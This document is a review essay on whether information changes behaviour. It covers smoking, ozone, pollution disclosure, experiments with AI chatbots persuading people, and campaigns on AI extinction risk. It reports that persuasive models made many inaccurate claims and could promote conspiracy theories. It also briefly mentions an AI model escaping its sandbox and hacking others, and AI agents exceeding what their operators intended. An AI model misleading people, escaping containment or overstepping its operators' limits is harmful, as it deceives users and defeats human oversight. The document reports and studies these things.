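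The economist Kenneth Warner tried to estimate the combined effect of everything that followed from the health evidence. Warner calculated how far consumption had dropped in years of major anti-smoking activity and carried part of each drop forward, since people who smoke less one year tend to smoke less the next. Without the anti-smoking campaign, Warner estimated, Americans would have smoked 79% more per adult in 1987 than they did. The figure rises only to 89% if price changes since 1963 count as part of the campaign, on the theory that legislators raised taxes because of the health evidence, which suggests that publicity mattered much more than price.

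The 79% depends heavily on what would have happened without the campaign. It implies that consumption would have reached about 5,700 cigarettes per adult, almost a third above the 1963 peak, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a projected rise that did not occur. Warner expected the rise because women would have kept taking up smoking as men had a few decades earlier. Warner's "campaign" also includes changing social norms and the spread of smoking restrictions, so the estimate covers much more than the effect of telling smokers about lung cancer.

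Cutler and Glaeser compared smoking across countries. In 2000, 19% of American adults smoked, compared with an average of 30% in Europe, although American cigarettes were 37% cheaper relative to other goods and American smoking rules were generally weaker. In surveys from 1994, 91% of Americans and 84% of Europeans thought smoking was harmful. Cutler and Glaeser estimate that such differences in belief explain between a quarter and half of the gap in smoking. But the American and European surveys asked different questions, and people in countries with little smoking may find its dangers easier to accept.

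Information probably accounts for much of the decline in smoking, but mostly over decades and partly through the laws and norms it helped produce. Higher prices would have reduced smoking even among people who knew nothing about the research, and smoke-free workplaces probably did too, because they make smoking inconvenient.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes out of the reaction unchanged.

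Sunstein (2008) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that researchers had linked ozone loss with skin cancer only two years earlier. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. After heavy news coverage, Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The government did not ban CFCs from most sprays until 1978.

This is a striking success for information, especially since giving up hairspray did almost nothing to protect the person who gave it up. Cutting one's own carbon emissions also brings almost no personal protection, but far fewer people have done it, probably because aerosols were easier to replace, with a roll-on deodorant or pump spray. The estimate has no comparison group, though, and some manufacturers were changing propellants during the same years, so news coverage may not explain the whole fall in demand.

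Sunstein thinks consumers also influenced the later regulation. Falling sales made CFC products less profitable, which weakened the industry's opposition to controls and encouraged it to develop substitutes. But consumers could do little about the CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial solvents. Reducing those took new chemicals and an international agreement.

### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

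Governments signed that agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, and later strengthened it to phase out CFCs. The US Senate approved it unanimously. In 1997, by contrast, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining a climate treaty on terms like those of the Kyoto Protocol.

Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to what Americans expected to gain and lose. For ozone, the benefits to the United States looked much larger than the cost of replacing CFCs. Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) summarises a 2012 article in which Sunstein argued that President Reagan saw avoided cancers alone as sufficient reason to act. For climate change, Americans expected high costs and a much smaller benefit to themselves.

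Orszag and Dinan (2008) recount in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain took the opposite positions from the United States. It was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases. Public understanding could explain both countries' positions only if Americans understood ozone better than climate and the British understood climate better than ozone. Different national interests are a simpler explanation.

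Producers' interests mattered too. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed controls in the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986. American companies had already lost most of their aerosol market, and a treaty would also restrict their foreign competitors. Large producers also stood to gain from a market for the substitutes they were developing.

The countries that made CFCs also stood to suffer from ozone loss, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019). Most were industrialised countries far from the equator, and they began phasing out the chemicals before the treaty required it. Legal Planet argues that they needed the treaty mainly to stop other countries from starting production. With climate change, mostly rich countries have the highest emissions per person, while poorer countries nearer the equator face the worst harm.

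Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's claim that the lesson of the ozone treaty is to apply cost-benefit analysis. Magraw (2008) objects that a far wider range of activities causes climate change, so limiting it takes many more measures. That is a serious problem for a comparison of only two treaties, because ozone negotiators had favourable cost estimates but also fewer products to replace and fewer companies to persuade, and any of these could have made agreement easier.

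Nobody would have estimated the benefits of saving the ozone layer without Molina and Rowland's finding, but much of the finding's effect came through officials and manufacturers. People who bought a refrigerator with a different coolant helped protect the ozone layer whether or not they knew what a CFC was.

### Making factories publish their emissions

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers that handled more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical to publish how much of it they released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figures in a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The first data covered 1987 and came out in June 1989.

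Disclosure can change the company that discloses, even if few citizens would read such a database. Managers have to add up their plant's releases, perhaps for the first time, and they know outsiders will see the total. Investors may expect lawsuits or clean-up costs, neighbours can use the figure in a complaint, and regulators can see which plants to inspect. A company may therefore act before anyone complains. In 1988, before the first data came out, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

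Investors responded to the first release of the inventory's figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected from the wider market. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns the day the figures came out, losing an average of about $4.1 million in share value. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with larger toxic releases.

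Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This fits the idea that investors pushed them to act. But if unexpectedly high pollution caused the largest falls, those companies may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, and may have faced more pressure from regulators and neighbours.

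Investors' reactions also varied by industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that investors rewarded electric utilities for lower emissions without punishing them for higher ones, but punished chemical companies for increases without rewarding reductions. A chemical company whose emissions were not rising would therefore have gained little in share price by reducing them.

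### Did releases really fall?

Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and policymakers judged the inventory a great success. But *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* questions whether communities could have forced this drop, since organising neighbours against a polluter takes time and money. Each resident also has a reason to leave the work to others, because everyone nearby gets the cleaner air.

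Other laws may have caused part of the fall. Congress tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990, and equipment that captures ordinary pollutants can also capture some toxic chemicals. Large manufacturers throughout the country had to report, so there was no obvious comparison group. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, noted that most of the research had studied share prices, and used plant-level data on oil refineries instead. A fall in a company's share price shows that investors noticed its pollution, but not whether its plants then polluted less.

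The companies also supplied the data themselves, often from estimates instead of measurements. A plant could report a lower figure just by changing its method of calculation. If it cut its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold, its releases of that chemical would disappear from the total, although most of the pollution continued. Companies could also switch to unlisted chemicals. The 43% is a fall in weight, which doesn't show how much the danger fell, because a kilogram of one chemical can be far more harmful than a kilogram of another.

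In 1998, by contrast, reported pollution rose sharply because fossil-fuel power plants and several other industries had to join the inventory, although they had been polluting all along. *Toxic Assets* finds that house prices in affected areas then fell by 2–3%, which suggests that buyers, or people advising them, had learned something new. Earlier research had found no such response to the inventory. As with the flood scores on Redfin, buyers could use the information to avoid a hazard or pay less for a house near it, but the lower prices did not make the air cleaner for the people who stayed.

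## Facts delivered in conversation by AI models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a person's objections, unlike a leaflet or a warning on a packet. A doctor can do this too, but only for one patient at a time, while a model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Researchers have used these models to test whether facts persuade people when the facts are chosen to address what each person believes.

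### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether facts can change minds, because many psychologists think people hold them to satisfy needs such as certainty or control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher.

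In the first study, a randomly chosen 60% of these believers discussed their theory with the model. The researchers had given it each person's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. The other 40% talked to it about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others (confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The standardised difference was 1.15, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect. It was probably this large in part because everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so their scores varied less. In a second study, the difference was 12.3 points. However, most people didn't abandon their theory. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the others.

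Costello and colleagues questioned participants from the first study again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory important to their worldview. It was larger among those who trusted institutions and generative AI, so trust in the source still mattered.

In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a formal warning about errors in the article. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explained that the screening rules in the article didn't match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, covering 2,094 people, and still report a drop in belief of about 20%. The exact figures above come from the original version, so they may change slightly. Brendan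 Nyhan, whose vaccine experiments were much less encouraging about corrections, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Which part of the conversation worked

People might have changed their minds because someone listened patiently, or because they think of machines as neutral. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation in an experiment with 1,297 people. Belief fell when the model said its goal was to change people's minds, when people were asked to debate it, when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. Belief did not fall measurably in only one version, where the model was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. With only about 160 people per version,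 the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that patient listening was not enough. Most people who felt persuaded also credited the evidence.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the supposed neutrality of machines doesn't explain the effect either.

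There is also some evidence that facts work better in a conversation than on a page. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Believers who discussed their theory with a model were less convinced afterward than people who read a fact sheet or chatted about something else (d = 0.38). This figure combines the two comparison groups, so it doesn't show how much better the conversation worked than the fact sheet.

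### More claims, less accuracy

A much larger project studied political opinions instead of conspiracy theories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it.

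The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

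Giving the model information about the person in advance, such as their views, age or party, added less than half a point. This is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, because people could still raise their own objections during the conversation.

The link between the number of claims and persuasion could be due to other differences between the instructions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared newer models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than that. When the researchers made some models write as slowly and briefly as a person, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and these models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.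 The restriction changed more than the number of claims, but participants' ratings suggest that they missed the information most. Their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, compared with about 7 for how well the model understood them.

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than inaccurate overall, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across all the models and instructions, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, it contained 22.1 claims, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate.

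The inaccurate claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. Telling one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. However, people didn't filter out the errors. In the experiments with debaters, inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

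Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and found that AI models could substantially raise belief in it as well as lower it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. People respond to what looks like evidence, so learning from a model brings them closer to expert opinion only if the information is correct.

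### What happened to the backfire effect

Much of the pessimism about whether facts change minds came from a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Jason Reifler, *When Corrections Fail*. In one experiment, 130 students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Some versions added a correction saying that investigators had found none. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

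In a much larger study, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably produced this backfire effect. Nyhan now agrees that it is rare.

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock uses many survey experiments to argue that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction, and by similar small amounts, when they get the same information. Suppose conservatives start at 30 on a scale of support for a policy and liberals at 70. If a report moves both groups up by four points, the gap is still 40, so an observer who looks only at the gap might wrongly conclude that the report had no effect.

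Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful correction. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies of corrections to scientific misinformation and concluded that the corrections were unsuccessful on average (d = 0.11, confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), Chan and Albarracín explain that they had compared how much belief a correction removed with how much remained.

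In a hypothetical example, people rate their belief in a false claim at 3 out of 10 if they have heard nothing about it, 7 if they have heard the misinformation, and 5 if they have heard both the misinformation and a correction. The correction removed two points of false belief and left two, so the score is zero. By this measure the correction failed to debunk the claim, although it undid half of the misinformation's effect.

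### Petitions, donations and vaccinations

The conspiracy experiments measured what people said they intended to do, such as join a protest, but not whether they did it. Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

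Conversations with the models raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave away an additional 4.9% of a bonus payment.

The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to support and sign a petition. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support but the worst at getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people make an if-then plan raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The model that concentrated on facts was also meant to get signatures, so the 16.2 points can't be attributed to information alone. Measuring the effect of information alone would require a model that explained the issue without asking anyone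 to sign.

The researchers concluded that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. But with so few versions, the confidence intervals are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate link is still possible. The results by group are more informative. Support rose mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Many of those who signed therefore needed only a request and an easy way to respond.

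The largest effect on donations came from a model instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which is information about response efficacy. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human experts, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking by text with the model or a professional fundraiser, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The model raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. This fits the evidence that fear messages work better when they include information that the remedy works, although the experiment didn't test the same model with other approaches.

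*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which neither AI nor human advisers changed how much real money people donated. Advice may differ from a sales pitch in this respect because it can lead some people to give more and others less.

Results for vaccination are mixed. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a trial in which too few parents clicked a link to book an appointment for a meaningful comparison. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* describes a more successful trial with 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. Those whose chatbot sent tailored messages and used AI to answer their questions were more likely to get vaccinated than those whose chatbot gave standard information and answered no questions. But participants were given more than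 facts, since the vaccine was free and the chatbot contacted them four times over three months.

None of these experiments checked whether anyone voted. Other studies have found that AI conversations can shift which candidate people say they prefer, but this doesn't show that their votes changed.

### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with human experts contacted their participants again. The table shows the effects relative to a neutral conversation. For opinions, both columns cover the people who answered the later survey.

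| Outcome | Right after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Opinions, after talking to a person | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Donations, after talking to AI | 21.3 pence of £1 | No detectable effect |
| Donations, after talking to a fundraiser | 6.6 pence of £1 | No detectable effect |

The delay was five to ten months for opinions and about four and a half months for donations. Political opinions faded much more than disbelief in conspiracy theories, which had held up for two months, though the different delays make this comparison rough. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political issue but may rarely hear a particular piece of evidence defended again after learning why it is false.

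The deficit model's assumption that information changes beliefs is therefore better founded than many of its critics held, at least when the information addresses a person's own reasons for a belief. Its assumption that changed beliefs lead to protective action still needs separate evidence. Giving a signature or a few pence is an action, but it takes far less effort than quitting smoking or walking to a distant well every day. The participants were also paid to take part, and someone who ignores leaflets about a hazard may be no more willing to spend ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot.

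## Informing the public and lawmakers about AI risk

Some AI researchers and campaigners think companies may build AI that nobody can control, and that it could kill everyone or permanently take away people's power over their own future. They call this existential risk. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Individuals can't avoid this danger by changing their own behavior, so warnings protect them mainly if they change what companies and governments do.

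### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that AI models that learn from human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

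*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that asked the audience, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. People could answer only in bands, so the median could move only by whole bands, and its rise should not be read as a 20-point increase. Most people (61%) chose the same band both times.

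| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates of the risk most, as the deficit model predicts. But familiarity had made no significant difference to estimates before the event, and afterwards the less familiar gave higher estimates than the more familiar. The event may have moved newcomers' estimates further from those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The researchers could be wrong, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but a higher estimate doesn't prove that people understand the risk better.

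The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from any wish to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the book and the study. The audience was also unusual, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure. They didn't check whether anyone still held the new opinion months later or had acted on it.

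Asking people whether a message changed their minds is even less reliable. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At an hour-long event at Harvard, where people gave an estimate before and after, only 33% raised theirs. The audiences and questions differed, but people who have just read a warning may be inclined to say it worked.

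### Headlines, essays and campaign messages

Randomised experiments give better evidence that a warning can raise concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe. They did not make people less concerned about present harms, which some critics of extinction warnings had feared would happen. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

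Experts seem harder to persuade, probably because they have already heard the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings did not significantly change the experts' beliefs, which fits the result at Harvard, where eight of the ten self-described experts kept the same estimate.

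That explanation is less convincing for local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a survey experiment from 2022 and 2023 in which a prompt about AI's long-term effects did not significantly change officials' answers. However, a survey prompt is a much weaker treatment than a meeting, and AI was far less capable then.

A message can also raise concern without making anyone want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no obvious connection between extinction and their own lives. Efficacy beliefs may matter too, since a parent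 can take a chatbot away from a child but can't do anything so direct about superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday worries about AI and expect this to create political demand for broader regulation. But such campaigns may not lead to broader regulation. A law that protects children from chatbots may do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a more powerful system, and legislators who pass it may think they have dealt with AI.

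One way round this is to start with the everyday worries. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence appealed to men and women of both ideologies. It started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophe. The sequence is promising, but these were focus groups, and it would take a randomised trial to measure its effect.

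### Do people who know more want more regulation?

The largest recent survey on the question is Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. In every country, people strongly agreed on average that AI requires regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it, after accounting for characteristics such as age, education and income. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference.

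In an experiment within the survey, Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the features of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked people to choose between them. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This shows what people want from a proposal, but not that knowledge or worry causes support for regulation, because the experiment didn't randomly vary how much participants knew about AI or how dangerous they thought it was. Someone who dislikes new technology may see AI as risky and want rules for it, and someone who wants rules may read more about AI as a result.

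Even if worry does increase support, people's opinion of existing rules may also matter. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal regulation depended largely on whether people thought current efforts were adequate. This is another correlation, but a causal link is plausible, because a person can be frightened of AI and still oppose a new law if they believe existing laws cover the problem. Further warnings about the danger wouldn't correct that belief.

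Lundgren and Tallberg also found that elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. A campaign that measures public opinion may therefore overestimate how strongly the most influential people favour safety.

### Emails to American state legislators

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what gets legislators interested in AI. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislators, almost every one in the country, and randomly assigned what each received (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some legislators received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received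 expert information with a fact sheet. The comparison group received background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some of the emails emphasised economic and international competition, and others ethical and social effects.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, a difference too small to favour either. Engagement meant clicking a link to the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending a webinar about AI. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 legislators had engaged in the comparison group, the figures would be 128 with expert information and 134 with a story. Ethical and economic messages did equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

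The comparison group received an email in which the think tank described itself, so the experiment tested whether legislators are more interested in a story or fact about AI than in that description. A positive result is therefore unsurprising. The experiment also measured attention, which may not change how legislators vote, and the emails were about AI policy in general, not extinction.

Legislators in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more with the emails, which suggests that they wanted information they lacked. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so emails may be least effective where legislators have the least staff support.

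### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meets lawmakers in person. It began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three staff working on this and no existing contacts. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices.

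The most detailed assessment of the British campaign is lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. It isn't independent, because lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 from the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

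The statement mentions that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It describes superintelligence as a threat to security, and its signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Signing therefore expresses a public policy preference, and signatories don't have to say that extinction is likely.

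Of the lawmakers who met with ControlAI and weren't already supporters, about 48.5% signed afterward. Lawmakers who agree to meet a campaign group are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore its emails, so this figure doesn't show that a meeting would persuade half of Parliament. ControlAI approached all British lawmakers, and according to lgonza, about 8.9% had signed, some of them without a meeting.

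It is also unclear how much of the 48.5% came from learning about the risk. The meetings combined information with a request to sign, and later signatories could see that colleagues from several parties had already signed. ControlAI could separate some of these influences with little extra effort by randomly choosing which lawmakers to approach first, as Zelizer did with bills for veterans, and comparing them with those it had not yet approached.

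Emails from constituents added much less. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent their representatives more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting, an effect the estimate doesn't include.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts it at or near the top for speed. It gained signatures at a rate of about 94 a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign. But Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" gained about 118 a year from 2005, and within three and a half years Parliament had passed the climate law it wanted. The Big Ask had far more staff, a coalition of over 100 organisations and around 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion.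 It also campaigned on a danger that most people had already heard of.

### What happened in Parliament

Two debates in the House of Lords followed ControlAI's briefings. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted the amendment with the organisation's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

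Sobel then introduced a separate bill in September to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

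The bill's next parliamentary stage was due on 13 November, but MPs probably didn't get to debate it, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

The signatures, debates and bill show that the campaign got legislators to act, an outcome that most of the experiments on legislators didn't measure. No binding rule has resulted yet.

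The timing helps separate the campaign's effect from that of the incidents. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute all reported cases in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, discussed these cases in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September. The 125 signatures came before that summer, so the incidents can't explain them. Both the information and the incidents contributed to what followed, since Sobel's bill came the day after Narayan's statement and the MP who led the November debate also cited the incidents.

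### Why Burnham spoke out

At first, the incidents didn't change the government's general approach. Zac Goldsmith, a peer who had signed the September letter, asked ministers what they were doing to get international regulation of superintelligence. In its reply on 28 September, the government repeated that existing regulators would regulate most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

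On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI might improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four principles for an international agreement: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI.

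The reasons Burnham gave come close to what the deficit model would predict. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and described this conclusion as highly uncertain. Burnham also credited conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had said intervention was needed. Two days earlier, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

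But the letter had arrived only the day before. By then Burnham had already been taking advice, and in September he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The letter may have served more to justify the new position than to cause it.

Incidents probably contributed as well. Burnham told the committee that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he suspected from its speed that the attackers had used AI.

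The messengers also had unusual authority, because the institute is part of the government and the company heads were warning about their own products. Companies had far better access to ministers than campaigners did. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or other supporters of AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Burnham's statement is good evidence that information can reach a prime minister, but we can't tell from it whether the same information would have had the same effect coming from a campaign group.

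The four principles are also proposals. They don't require any company to do anything, and they fall well short of the ban that Sobel and ControlAI want.

### Employees and executives who already knew

People who work at AI companies need a briefing less than almost anyone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

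Knowledge of the technology surely helped the signatories write and sign the letter, but it can't fully explain why they did, because many colleagues with similar knowledge didn't sign. Some may have judged the risk differently, and others may have agreed but feared for their careers. Signing alongside a thousand others is safer than speaking out alone, so the coalition probably made signing easier. A survey of both groups could show whether they differed more in their beliefs about the danger or about what signing would achieve.

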